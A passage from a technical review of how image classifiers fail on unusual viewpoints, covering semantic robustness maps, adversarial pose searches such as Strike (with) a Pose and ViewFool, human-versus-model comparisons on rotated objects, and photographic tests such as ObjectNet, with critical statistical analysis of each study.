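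To avoid computing integrals along the edges of a two-angle box, the method also approximates each one from the values at the corners. It never samples the interior, so a pocket of low scores in the middle doesn't affect the box's growth. The corners can also skip over a pocket as the box grows, because a 50° square on a plateau expands by 4.5° on each side per step.

The black-box method needs fewer pictures than a complete map only when there are more parameters. With two angles, it evaluates four inner and four outer corners at each step, or 6,400 pictures in 800 steps, which is more than the complete map requires. With eight parameters, it needs 512 pictures per step, or about 410,000 in total, far fewer than the 10¹⁸ in a complete map. But α = 0.05 limits how many parameters the method can handle. With n parameters, the outer box has (1 + α)ⁿ times the volume of the inner one, and on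 a plateau, growing the box lowers the loss only while that ratio is below 2. With fifteen or more parameters, the ratio exceeds 2, and the method would shrink a box even on a perfect plateau.

### The Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio

Hamdi and Ghanem summarise a network with the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio (SRVR), the average size of the regions grown from several starting viewpoints divided by the size of the whole map. They used four fixed starting points for every shape, took the mean of the three methods' region sizes, and averaged over all shapes and classes. The table also gives each network's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's first answer is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five answers is right.

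| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | SRVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 7.13% | 16.79% |
| VGG-11 | 30.98% | 11.37% | 9.72% |
| AlexNet | 43.45% | 20.91% | 8.87% |
| InceptionV3 | 22.55% | 6.44% | 7.92% |

The map covers 360° by 100°, so ResNet50's ratio corresponds to a square about 78° on a side, and InceptionV3's to a square about 53° on a side. InceptionV3 made the fewest errors on photographs and had the smallest regions. AlexNet made nearly twice as many errors as InceptionV3, and its regions were slightly larger.

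The comparison is probably unfair to the other three networks. Hamdi and Ghanem accepted a shape only if ResNet50's average score for it across viewpoints reached 0.1. They needed a rule like this because the map is blank for an object that a network never recognises. But this rule removes the shapes ResNet50 classifies worst and keeps shapes that AlexNet or InceptionV3 may classify just as badly. Repeating the selection with each network in turn would show how much of ResNet50's lead comes from the rule.

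The ratio also depends on the region-growing methods, which measure different things even in one dimension, and it has no margin of error. With two angles, a simpler alternative is to calculate the share of viewpoints on the finished map where the score exceeds, say, 0.9. The results are from 2020, when the networks were already old, and each architecture appears only once. They support the claim that accuracy on photographs does not determine robustness to viewpoint, but they are weak evidence about which architecture is better.

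### Pockets of failure inside confident regions

InceptionV3's maps had small areas of very low confidence inside large areas of very high confidence, most visibly for complicated shapes such as chairs. Hamdi and Ghanem call these small areas semantic traps. They are dangerous because tests at a few nearby viewpoints would all succeed. If a robot's camera recognised a chair at 30° and 50°, its makers might reasonably expect it to recognise the chair at 40°.

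They conclude that more confident networks tend to have traps inside their confident regions. Part of this pattern could come from the softmax. When two classes compete and their scores differ by d, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If turning the chair changes d smoothly from 5 to −5, confidence in "chair" falls from 99.3% to 0.7%. In a second network whose scores are half as large, confidence would fall from 92.4% to 7.6%, and the label would become wrong at the same angle. The first network's map would show sharper contrast, although both networks make the same mistakes. Plotting the predicted label alongside the confidence would separate real differences in recognition from differences in scale.

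Gaps in the training photographs seem unlikely to explain very narrow traps, since photographers have little reason to avoid 40° while often choosing 30° and 50°. Competition from another class is a more plausible explanation, as with the laptop and the mattress. Hamdi and Ghanem allow that a trap may come from the architecture, the training procedure, the loss or the dataset.

### What averaging can remove

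A single network's map mixes the effects of its data with the effects of its design. To separate them, Hamdi and Ghanem average the maps over ten shapes per class and several networks trained on ImageNet. They reason that the effects particular to each network will cancel out, leaving only the influence of the shared data. The averaged map for cups has low-score areas, which they describe in the caption as angles that are "probably not well-represented" in ImageNet. Elsewhere they are less cautious and treat low-score areas shared by the networks as a sign of bias in the data.

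The reasoning depends on what the networks have in common. As a simplification, write network i's score at viewpoint u as

fᵢ(u) = c(u) + s(u) + eᵢ(u)

where c is the effect of training coverage, s is the effect of everything else the networks share, and eᵢ is particular to one network. Averaging reduces the last term and leaves c and s exactly as they were. A low average could come from either.

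Averaging may not even remove much of the last term. If the eᵢ have standard deviation σ and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average over M networks is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Averaging four independent networks only halves the standard deviation. If the networks have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.79σ, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 0.71σ.

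Several factors belong in s. All four networks are convolutional and combine small patches into larger features in similar ways, so they may share a weakness that comes from their design rather than their training photographs. They were all given the same renderings of the same ten cups, which had passed the same test with ResNet50. They also used the same list of labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "cup" and "coffee mug", so a clear view of the handle could lower the score for "cup" in every network by raising the score for "coffee mug". Some views are ambiguous for any classifier, such as a cup seen from directly above, which can look much like a bowl.

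The renderer is perhaps the least serious of these problems. *3DB* (2021), a system for testing image models on high-fidelity renderings, reports that its findings in simulation predicted the models' behaviour in the physical world. That offers some reassurance about rendered objects in general, but it does not show that every renderer is reliable, and Hamdi and Ghanem chose theirs because it supplies gradients.

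Shared errors are common in other viewpoint tasks. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether language models with image input could recognise the layout of a scene after the camera moved. Over 100 trials, pairs of models had an average agreement of 0.18 on which trials they got right, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average between humans and models was 0.05. If 0.18 is a fair guide to ρ, averaging any number of such models would leave a standard deviation of at least 0.42σ. Recognising a layout is different from naming an object, but the result makes independent errors a poor default assumption.

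*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) gives an example with newer networks, which had to mark the parts of a picture that belong to an object, given reference pictures of it from known angles. Accuracy usually fell as the new view moved away from the reference angles, but every model did poorly on guitar stands at every level of difficulty. An average over those models would still show guitar stands as a weak class, but not whether the cause was too few photographs or a difficult shape.

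Knowing the training views allows a more direct test of the link between maps and coverage. *MOO* (2026) uses computer-generated images of cattle from eight elevation ranges, and the task is to match pictures of the same animal. It trained one model on each range and tested each model on all eight. Every model did best on the range it was trained on and worse on ranges farther from it. The peak of each profile therefore matched the elevations of the training pictures, which supports part of Hamdi and Ghanem's reading.

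However, the decline was much larger for models trained on low views and tested on high views than for the reverse. Two elevations equally far from the training data could therefore have very different scores, and someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that one was better covered. The models trained at 40° and above also did substantially better overall, so some views seem to be more useful than others, regardless of how many there are.

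A low score in the cup's averaged map is a good reason to check whether ImageNet lacks photographs of cups from that viewpoint. Hamdi and Ghanem did not compare the map with a count of ImageNet's cup photographs, so the maps suggest where coverage may be sparse but don't establish it.

### Instability in a network's features

Averaged maps cannot distinguish a view that is hard because it is rare from one that is hard because it hides the object's shape. Michalkiewicz and colleagues, whose accidental and out-of-distribution views appeared earlier, try to make that distinction from a network's features, without using its labels. For a viewpoint v with neighbouring viewpoints N(v), they calculate the instability

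ins(v) = (1/|N(v)|) · Σ d(g(v), g(u)), summed over all u in N(v)

where g(v) is the list of features for the picture from v, and d is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If two neighbours are at distances of 0.20 and 0.30, the instability is 0.25. They set the cut-off for the top 3% of views separately for each network.

They applied this to nine networks and two image collections. The first has 8,200 household objects from a shopping catalogue, each rendered at 72 azimuths 5° apart, for a total of 590,400 views. The second has frames from videos in which people walked around everyday objects. They named the two clusters of unstable views after looking at samples from each.

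A human annotator's labels give reason to doubt the division. The annotator picked 1,000 accidental and 1,000 non-accidental views from the catalogue, and the networks' accidental groups matched these labels 78.3% of the time on average. When the researchers ignored the clusters and counted every unstable view as accidental, the match rose to 89.8%. The annotator therefore considered many of the supposedly out-of-distribution views accidental.

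If out-of-distribution views reflected gaps in the training data, networks trained on the same data should agree on which views are out-of-distribution. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured agreement between two networks as the number of views that both put in a group, divided by the number that at least one put there. Average agreement was 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for out-of-distribution views. The figure for stable views means little because each network labels 97% of all views stable, so two networks with no unstable views in common would still score 0.94.

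The low agreement of 0.12 is more informative. Three of the networks, DINO, DeiT III and MAE, learned from ImageNet, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues report in their supplement that their overlaps on these views were 0.19, 0.10 and 0.04. The highest overlap among all nine networks was 0.28, between ConvNeXt and DINOv2. Sharing a dataset did not make networks unstable at the same views, so most of this instability must depend on something else, such as the architecture or the training objective. In the published version, Michalkiewicz and colleagues changed the name "out-of-distribution" to "other".

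The new name fits the group better because the group includes sudden changes of lighting, blurred frames and partly hidden objects, as well as objects seen from behind or upside down.

The networks could share gaps in coverage despite the low overlap. The 3% limit is strict, so both could perform poorly on a view that falls in the top 3% for only one of them. Instability also measures something different from a low score. Suppose a network's training data contains no rear views of kettles, and the network gives all such views nearly the same features, close to those of a jug. Its features would hardly change between 170° and 175°, so those views would count as stable even though the network would misclassify all of them. The method is more likely to detect the edges of a wide gap than its interior, whereas a semantic map would show low confidence across the whole gap.

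Further training can improve a classifier's accuracy on accidental views. CLIP, choosing among the catalogue's category names without further training, ranked the right one first for 40.2% of stable views and 0.8% of accidental ones. When Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a single new layer on CLIP's features, using other objects from the same catalogue, accuracy rose to 89.6% on stable views and 63.2% on accidental ones. The pictures still hid most of each object's shape, but the new layer could learn which categories tend to appear as a thin line in this catalogue, much as a classifier learns that a flat rectangle is usually a laptop. A view can therefore be both ambiguous and short of training examples, so treating every view as only one or the other will misdescribe some of them.

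## Searching rendered objects for views that fail

A semantic map tests every viewpoint on a grid, so it shows what share of them a classifier gets wrong. A search looks only for failures. It starts from one view, measures how the classifier's output changes as the object or camera moves, and then changes the view in the direction that makes the output worse. This takes much less computation than a grid when a scene has many parameters, but a search's success rate doesn't measure how often the classifier fails. A search that always finds a failure would succeed in 100% of its runs whether the classifier failed on one view in 10,000 or on half of all views. Random sampling does estimate how common failures are, but only for the distribution the samples were drawn from.

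### Thirty objects in random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 with both random sampling and search. They bought about a hundred 3D models and kept 30, each matching an ImageNet class that might appear near a road. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a jeep, and the rest included a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. They drew each object on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour, so the surroundings gave no clues.

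Alcorn and colleagues first tested Inception-v3 on ordinary views, with the objects upright, centred and turned in steps of 30° at three distances. It classified 83.2% of these images correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. Rendering alone therefore did not make it less accurate, although the researchers had kept only 3D models that it recognised well.

They then varied all six pose parameters. Three are rotations. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it to one side. The other three are its horizontal position, vertical position and depth. The program drew each angle uniformly from the full circle and the depth uniformly from a fixed range, and put the object's centre anywhere in the frame. It made a million pictures of each object under each of three lighting levels.

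Inception-v3 classified a median of 3.09% of these pictures correctly. *Supplementary materials for Strike (with) a Pose* lists the accuracy for each object, from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. Across the 30 objects, the wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

Most errors had low confidence. The median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones. But errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 occurred throughout the range of every pose parameter, and a typical object received 240 different wrong labels at about that confidence.

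Alcorn and colleagues also measured how far they had to move an object to cause an error. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, then redrew one pose parameter 100 times while keeping the rest fixed. The median smallest change that caused an error was 10.31° for yaw, 8.02° for pitch and 9.17° for roll. Many of the starting poses may already have been close to ones the model misclassifies, so a bus in a typical roadside view might tolerate a larger turn.

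### How the sampling produces 3.09%

No camera on a road would see objects in this mixture of poses. Pitch and roll are both within 30° of zero in 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36, of pictures. A half-turn in both also leaves the object upright, facing the other way, which doubles the share to 1/18. Alcorn and colleagues' settings for a second renderer, which they matched closely to the main one, put the object between 2 and 30 units from the camera, while their check on ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. If distance is uniform from 2 to 30, one picture in seven falls between 4 and 8, so only about one in 126, or 0.8%, shows a roughly upright object at an ordinary distance.

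Suppose a classifier is right on 83% of those pictures and on 2.45% of all others. Its accuracy under uniform sampling is 0.008 × 83% + 0.992 × 2.45%, or about 3.1%. If 95% of the views in actual use were ordinary, its accuracy would be 79%, and if half were ordinary, 43%. This illustration is rough because it assumes that accuracy stays at 83% for objects tilted by up to 30°, but it shows how much overall accuracy depends on the choice of poses.

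Sampling rotations "uniformly" can mean more than one thing. If yaw, pitch and roll are each drawn uniformly, a third of the samples have a pitch within 30° of a quarter-turn up or down, compared with 13% if every orientation in space is equally likely.

Distance can't be the whole explanation. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random sampling with three footballs, Inception-v3 was wrong only 4% to 5% of the time. At the far end of the range, a football appears as small as a bus, but it looks much the same however it turns. Error rates were 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a table-tennis ball, though the wrong labels were often reasonable, such as "golf ball".

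### Following the gradient to a chosen label

To search for a particular mistake, Alcorn and colleagues picked a wrong label t and looked for the pose w that gave it the highest probability. They minimised the loss L = −ln p_t, where p_t is the probability of the wrong label. Their main renderer could not calculate how L depends on the pose, so they estimated each slope from two pictures:

∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h

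Here h is a small change, 0.001. The search used the sine and cosine of each angle, so that 0° and 360° counted as the same, and this brought the total to nine numbers. Each step of the search took two pictures for each number, or 18, so a run of 100 steps took 1,800. Each run started from the best of 300 random poses.

The gradient-based search made the chosen label the top answer in 92% of runs, compared with 78% for a random search, and reached a median probability of 0.41 instead of 0.29. But the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had most often produced for each object. The experiment therefore shows that gradients help reach labels the classifier already gives an object in some views, but it did not test whether they can produce an arbitrary label, such as "goldfish" for a bus.

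### Searching for a distribution of viewpoints

A single failing pose may be so precise that no real camera would hit it, and a purchased 3D model may not match any real object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems by searching for a region of viewpoints where the classifier fails and by building a digital copy of an object from pictures.

The copy is a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small neural network trained on one object. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is a colour c and a density τ. To colour a pixel, a program follows the line of sight through that pixel, takes a series of points along it and computes

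C = Σᵢ Tᵢ · αᵢ · cᵢ

where αᵢ = 1 − exp(−τᵢδᵢ) is the opacity of point i, δᵢ is the distance to the next point, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past all the nearer points. If the line meets a red haze with an opacity of 0.3 and then a solid grey surface, the pixel is 30% red and 70% grey. Training adjusts the network until its pixels match those in about 100 pictures from known camera positions. It can then draw the object from new ones.

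Let v be the six numbers that describe the camera's rotation and position, R(v) the resulting picture, f the classifier and y the correct label. ViewFool looks for the probability distribution p over v that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

The first term is the average loss on views drawn from p. An average can't exceed its largest member, so with this term alone the best p would put all its probability on the view with the highest loss. The entropy H(p) = −E[ln p(v)] is larger when p is more spread out, and λ sets its weight relative to the average loss.

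The distribution p consists of six bell curves, one per parameter, squeezed to fit within fixed limits. At each of 100 steps, the program draws 50 views, records the loss on each and shifts the curves towards the views with higher losses. The method requires only the classifier's output, whereas calculating exact gradients through the renderer would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one 400 × 400 picture.

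Dong and colleagues tested this on 100 computer models of objects in ImageNet classes. With λ = 0, the yaw angles found against ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 4.6°, and 92.0% of views drawn from p failed. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation rose to 21.6° and the failure rate fell to 88.8%. In pictures of the original objects from the central viewpoint, ResNet-50 failed on 91 of the 100 with λ = 0.01 and 87 with λ = 0, so the failures were not just caused by flaws in the NeRF copies.

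In the same experiment, ResNet-50 failed on 19% of the ordinary views used to train the NeRFs, 54% of random views within the search limits, and 89% of views found by the search. The first two figures are estimates of how common failures are under different rules for choosing views, while the third also depends on how well the search worked.

Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search on rendered copies of them, and filmed each real object from around the viewpoint the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus and a pineapple. It made no errors on the eighth, an orange.

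ImageNet-V is a set of 10,000 pictures for comparing other classifiers. It contains 100 views of each of the 100 original objects, all on white backgrounds, drawn from the distributions of views found to fool ResNet-50. In 2022 tests, most of 40 classifiers were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The best, a large Vision Transformer trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, scored 49.85%. The test favours networks that are unlike ResNet-50, because ImageNet-V consists of views that ResNet-50 gets wrong.

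That bias probably does not explain the whole advantage of transformers, which had the highest scores. When Dong and colleagues searched against a Vision Transformer instead, Inception-v3 failed on 78.7% of the resulting views, and Swin-B, another transformer, failed on 59.0%.

### What networks have in common

If views chosen to fool one network also fool others, the networks' shared training photographs are an obvious possible cause. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9 and tested them on two other ImageNet networks. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of these poses, and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4%.

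However, AlexNet also misclassified a median of 99.67% of *random* poses. Its error rate was only about a quarter of a percentage point higher on poses that fooled Inception-v3, so the 99.9% is almost no evidence that the two networks share particular weaknesses. If the two networks failed independently at their median rates, both would fail on 96.6% of random poses (0.969 × 0.997). ResNet-50's 99.4% is also hard to interpret without the same baseline.

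ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1% of its own. Both rates are far higher than chance would produce if the networks spread their errors evenly over hundreds of labels.

Inception-v3's failures were also more clearly linked to those of YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, MS COCO. On 13 objects whose classes appear in both collections, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, compared with 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and confidently. ImageNet photographs alone can't explain this difference. Both collections may lack overturned buses because people rarely photograph them. The poses may also be harder for any network of this kind.

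Alcorn and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true: ImageNet omits uncommon poses, and the networks are fragile even near poses it contains. To test for omissions, they compared some failing poses with all the training photographs of the same class, about 1,300 each, and found that none of the five nearest photographs looked similar to the failing pose. This is better evidence of an omission than a low confidence score because it involves the photographs themselves. But they measured nearness with AlexNet's features, and a network that doesn't recognise an overturned bus may not place two overturned buses close together. A person could check for missed matches in a single class by looking through all 1,300 photographs.

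Madan, Pfister and colleagues have shown that searches can also find errors in models trained on evenly spread views, so a model can fail on views that are not rare in its training data.

### Adding the failing poses to training

Training on the missing poses tests the data explanation more directly. Alcorn and colleagues added 1,300 misclassified poses of each of their 30 objects to ImageNet and trained AlexNet on the enlarged set. They then tested it on random poses of those objects and of seven new objects from the same classes, such as a different school bus.

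| Objects | Error of ordinary AlexNet | Error after adding poses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| 7 new ones | 99.81% | 89.2% |

Adding the poses to the training data almost solved the problem for the objects used in training, but helped very little with other objects of the same class. Objects in a class such as "school bus" vary in shape and colour as well as pose, and 1,300 pictures of one bus show only the variation in pose.

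The design has flaws that could have produced the same pattern. The added pictures had a plain grey background and were put into 30 new classes. The network could have used the background to recognise pictures from those classes, then told the objects apart by colour alone. Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge both shortcuts. They suspected that many more objects would help, but knew of no public collection with enough realistic 3D models to test this.

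### Hard views and unfamiliar views

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) tested rotation separately from distance by rendering 17 objects at a fixed size and turning them about one axis at a time. This produced 27,540 images of objects rotated more than 10° from upright. The 38 networks they tested were 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points less accurate on these images than on upright views, with an average drop of 29.5 points. Every network did worst near 90°.

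These losses are much milder than a 3.09% success rate would suggest, and combining changes explains some of the difference. Turning the objects about three axes at once lowered accuracy by another 6 to 16.5 points. With changes in size as well, the total loss was 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, accuracy under both rotation and size change was close to the product of the accuracies under each alone. If each were 60%, the product would be 36%, and each further independent change would lower it again.

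Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop in accuracy. Networks with more training data generally did better, perhaps because their data included more of the unusual poses. But SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, did not beat Noisy Student, whose training had included artificially rotated and sheared copies of images. A smaller network trained in the same way as Noisy Student, on the same 300 million images, did no better than many networks trained on less data.

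Abbas and Deny point out that some errors are unavoidable because a jeep seen from below could be any car. Mistaking a cannon for a harp, as one network did at 90°, is a different kind of error. People can help distinguish the two, since a picture they recognise must contain enough information to identify the object.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used pictures of 51 objects. There was one upright picture of each object, plus 51 rotated pictures that an EfficientNet had classified correctly and 45 that it had misclassified. Viewers chose between the correct name and one of EfficientNet's wrong guesses, so random answers would score 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise to interrupt further processing. All 24 then repeated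 the test with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
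| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The lower seven rows list models that work with both images and text. An answer outside the two options counted as wrong, so a model could score below 50%.

If viewers guess whenever they don't recognise an object, and half their guesses are right, a score of 67.1% means they recognised only (0.671 − 0.5)/0.5, or 34%, of the objects. The same calculation gives 98% for people without a time limit. The choice of pictures put the classifiers at some disadvantage, since a neural network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. On the other rotated pictures, people were almost always right, while the best of the five classifiers scored 82%.

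The human scores rule out ambiguity as the main cause of these errors, because people with enough time could nearly always pick the right name. They do not show that the classifiers lacked training examples. People's accuracy on rotated pictures rose by almost 19 points when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds, although their experience of the objects was the same. Some views seem to need more processing, however familiar the object is. The five classifiers apply a fixed sequence of calculations to every picture, so they may fail because they lack that extra processing, because they have seen few such views, or both. The comparison between 150 milliseconds and unlimited time is a weaker test of the effect of viewing time, because in the unlimited test people had seen the pictures before and had the two names in front of them from the start.

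Ollikka and colleagues also compared which pictures each viewer got wrong. Two viewers with high accuracy will often agree by chance, so they used a measure that removes chance agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which two viewers, human or classifier, are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Agreement was higher among the classifiers than between classifiers and people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The classifiers averaged 80.0% accuracy on rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly and 54.2% on those it had misclassified. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets.

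All five classifiers finished their training on ImageNet's categories, although some had first trained on much larger collections, so shared data may explain some of their shared errors. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied too much on details. All five mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, while people usually saw the overall structure even at a 40-millisecond exposure.

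### Newer models

By 2024, one family of models could nearly match people on these pictures, so the 97% failure rate from 2018 applies to an earlier generation of models. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell why Gemini did so well. Its training data may have included more rotated objects or the same 3D models from the web, or it may have made better use of the two names in the question.

A search could still find pictures that were difficult for models of that period. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) assembled 215 pictures of objects in altered 3D positions, including physical re-creations. A search had selected these pictures because they caused errors, and most of the 13 models tested, which combine images and text, scored below 50% on them. As with ImageNet-V, this selection makes the scores a poor guide to how often such models fail in ordinary use.

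Later tests focus more on identifying the rotation than on naming the object. In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognised upright pictures and identified more than 70% of upside-down ones. They had more trouble with quarter-turns. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Gemini models better at 90° turns and worse at 270° turns, and had the opposite effect on GPT models. This suggests that the request changed which answer the models tended to give more than it helped them tell the two turns apart.

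*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open-source models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had turned. When they chose among three ranges for the size of the turn, they scored 39.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Commercial models did better but had the same weakness. In the scene-layout test of *4MT-VLM*, none of 14 open models scored above 31% from new viewpoints, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 15% to 75% as the scenes gained landmarks. A model can fail these tests and still name a rotated object, since naming it doesn't require knowing how far it has turned.

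*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) bears more directly on training coverage. People and models saw pictures taken from different viewpoints and had to pick the one that showed a different object from the others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9%. DINOv2, which learned from single pictures, scored 28.5%. VGGT, which uses DINOv2 as its first stage but learned from several views of the same scene, scored 83.0%. Training on several views of a scene may therefore supply much of what single pictures leave out. But VGGT also differs from DINOv2 in its architecture and training task, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the additional views.

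## Testing class and viewpoint performance on photographs

With renders, researchers can change one thing at a time, but the materials, lighting and surroundings are usually simplified. Photographs have real texture, shadows and clutter, but lack that control. If someone photographs a kettle from above instead of from the front, the background changes from a wall to a worktop, the light falls differently and the handle may hide the lid, so a classifier's wrong answer could have several causes. *OOWL500* (2021) proposes using drones to photograph objects from set positions, and says it is hard to collect large numbers of everyday photographs with uncommon views, poor lighting or blur.

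Several groups have built photographic tests that give some control over how the images vary. None of them measures how often the views that classifiers get wrong appeared in the training data, so they support only limited conclusions about coverage.

### Household objects in random positions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on each worker's phone gave a type of object, one of four rooms, one of three camera positions (above the object, at 45° or from the side) and one of 50 rotations. The phone showed the rotation as an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, then laid the box over the camera's picture so the worker could line up the chair with it. Workers saw no example photographs, because these might have steered them towards typical chairs. They could match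 a requested rotation to within about 20°, though some objects were harder to turn than others.

Barbu and colleagues discarded almost half of the pictures, including many that workers had taken of a screen instead of an object, and kept 50,000 in 313 classes. Each class has about 160 pictures for 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations of room, camera position and object rotation, so most combinations have no pictures. The viewpoint depends on both camera position and object rotation. For example, a camera beside a chair lying on its back can capture the seat much as a camera above an upright chair does.

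Six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the 113 classes that the two collections share. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet photographs right. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in each scene and were right about 95% of the time.

Part of the drop comes from extra objects in the photographs rather than from unusual views. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, pointed out that ImageNet photographs usually show one object, while ObjectNet photographs often show several. A network might label the table when the expected answer is the banana on it. Borji drew a box around the right object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. This raised accuracy 10 to 15 points above the published scores, leaving a drop of 25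 to 35 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

With Borji's own code, cropping the pictures to the boxes added 20 to 30 points, but the starting score on the whole pictures was lower. Borji estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to Barbu and colleagues' results, at least 15 points of the drop would remain. Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing clutter, so the gain reflects both changes. Unusual views may explain some of the remaining drop, but Borji also found hands covering objects, dim light, atypical examples of a class and some wrong labels.

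Barbu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each control separately. For every class, they ranked the rooms, rotations and camera positions from best to worst, then averaged the scores at each rank across classes. For ResNet-152, the gap between best and worst was about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera position. They argue that a network unaffected by these settings would have fairly similar scores from best to worst.

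But ranking camera positions or rooms within each class produces a gap by chance. The shared classes have about 55 pictures for each camera position. If a network's true accuracy is 29% at every position, its score on 55 pictures has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of three scores beats the worst by about 10 points on average. With four rooms and 41 pictures per room, the expected gap is about 15 points. These figures are slightly too large because classes with very high or very low accuracy would have smaller chance gaps. Still, much of the reported effect of camera position, and perhaps nearly all of the effect of the room, could be noise. Ranking the positions or rooms on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this problem.

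In 2019, Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was closing, but by 2025 it had mostly closed. *DINOv3* (2025) compares models by keeping their image features fixed and training a single new layer on the ImageNet classes. SigLIP 2, which was trained on captioned pictures, scored 89.1% on ImageNet and 78.6% on ObjectNet. This gap of about 10 points is roughly a quarter of the original one, although the two scores cover different lists of classes. On ObjectNet, DINOv3, which was trained without labels, scored slightly higher than SigLIP 2, 13 points higher than its predecessor DINOv2, and just below the model from *Perception Encoder* (2025).

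The new layer learned to assign labels from the same ImageNet photographs, with the same habitual views, as the 2019 networks. The improvement therefore came from the features, which the newer models learned from much larger collections. Those collections may contain more of the missing views, more household objects or more clutter, and the models are also larger. An average score can't separate these explanations. Copies of ObjectNet pictures could also have entered a web collection. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every picture to make such copies easier to find.

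An earlier experiment also suggests that the features matter. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures, a one-time exception to their rule against training on the dataset. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, but only to 50% with 64. They took the modest gain as evidence that the controls make ObjectNet difficult. It could also mean that the older features lacked information that retraining the last layer could not restore.

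ObjectNet is evidence that the 2019 networks depended on conditions common in ImageNet, but it does not show that ImageNet lacked any particular view of a chair.

### Factors behind errors on ordinary photographs

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) labelled existing photographs instead of staging new ones. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, with three prototypes of its class. They marked which of sixteen factors made the picture different, including pose, background, colour, texture, lighting, size in the frame and whether something blocked the object. The prototypes were the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence, so the labels describe how a picture differs from the ones that were easiest for that network to classify.

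Annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the pictures, since two photographs rarely show an object in the same position. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues identified the main difference in each picture by using a language model to match the annotator's written explanation to the closest ticked factor. Pose was the main difference in 15,031 pictures, texture in 283 and an object blocking the view in 80.

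They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with that factor) / (1 − accuracy on all pictures)

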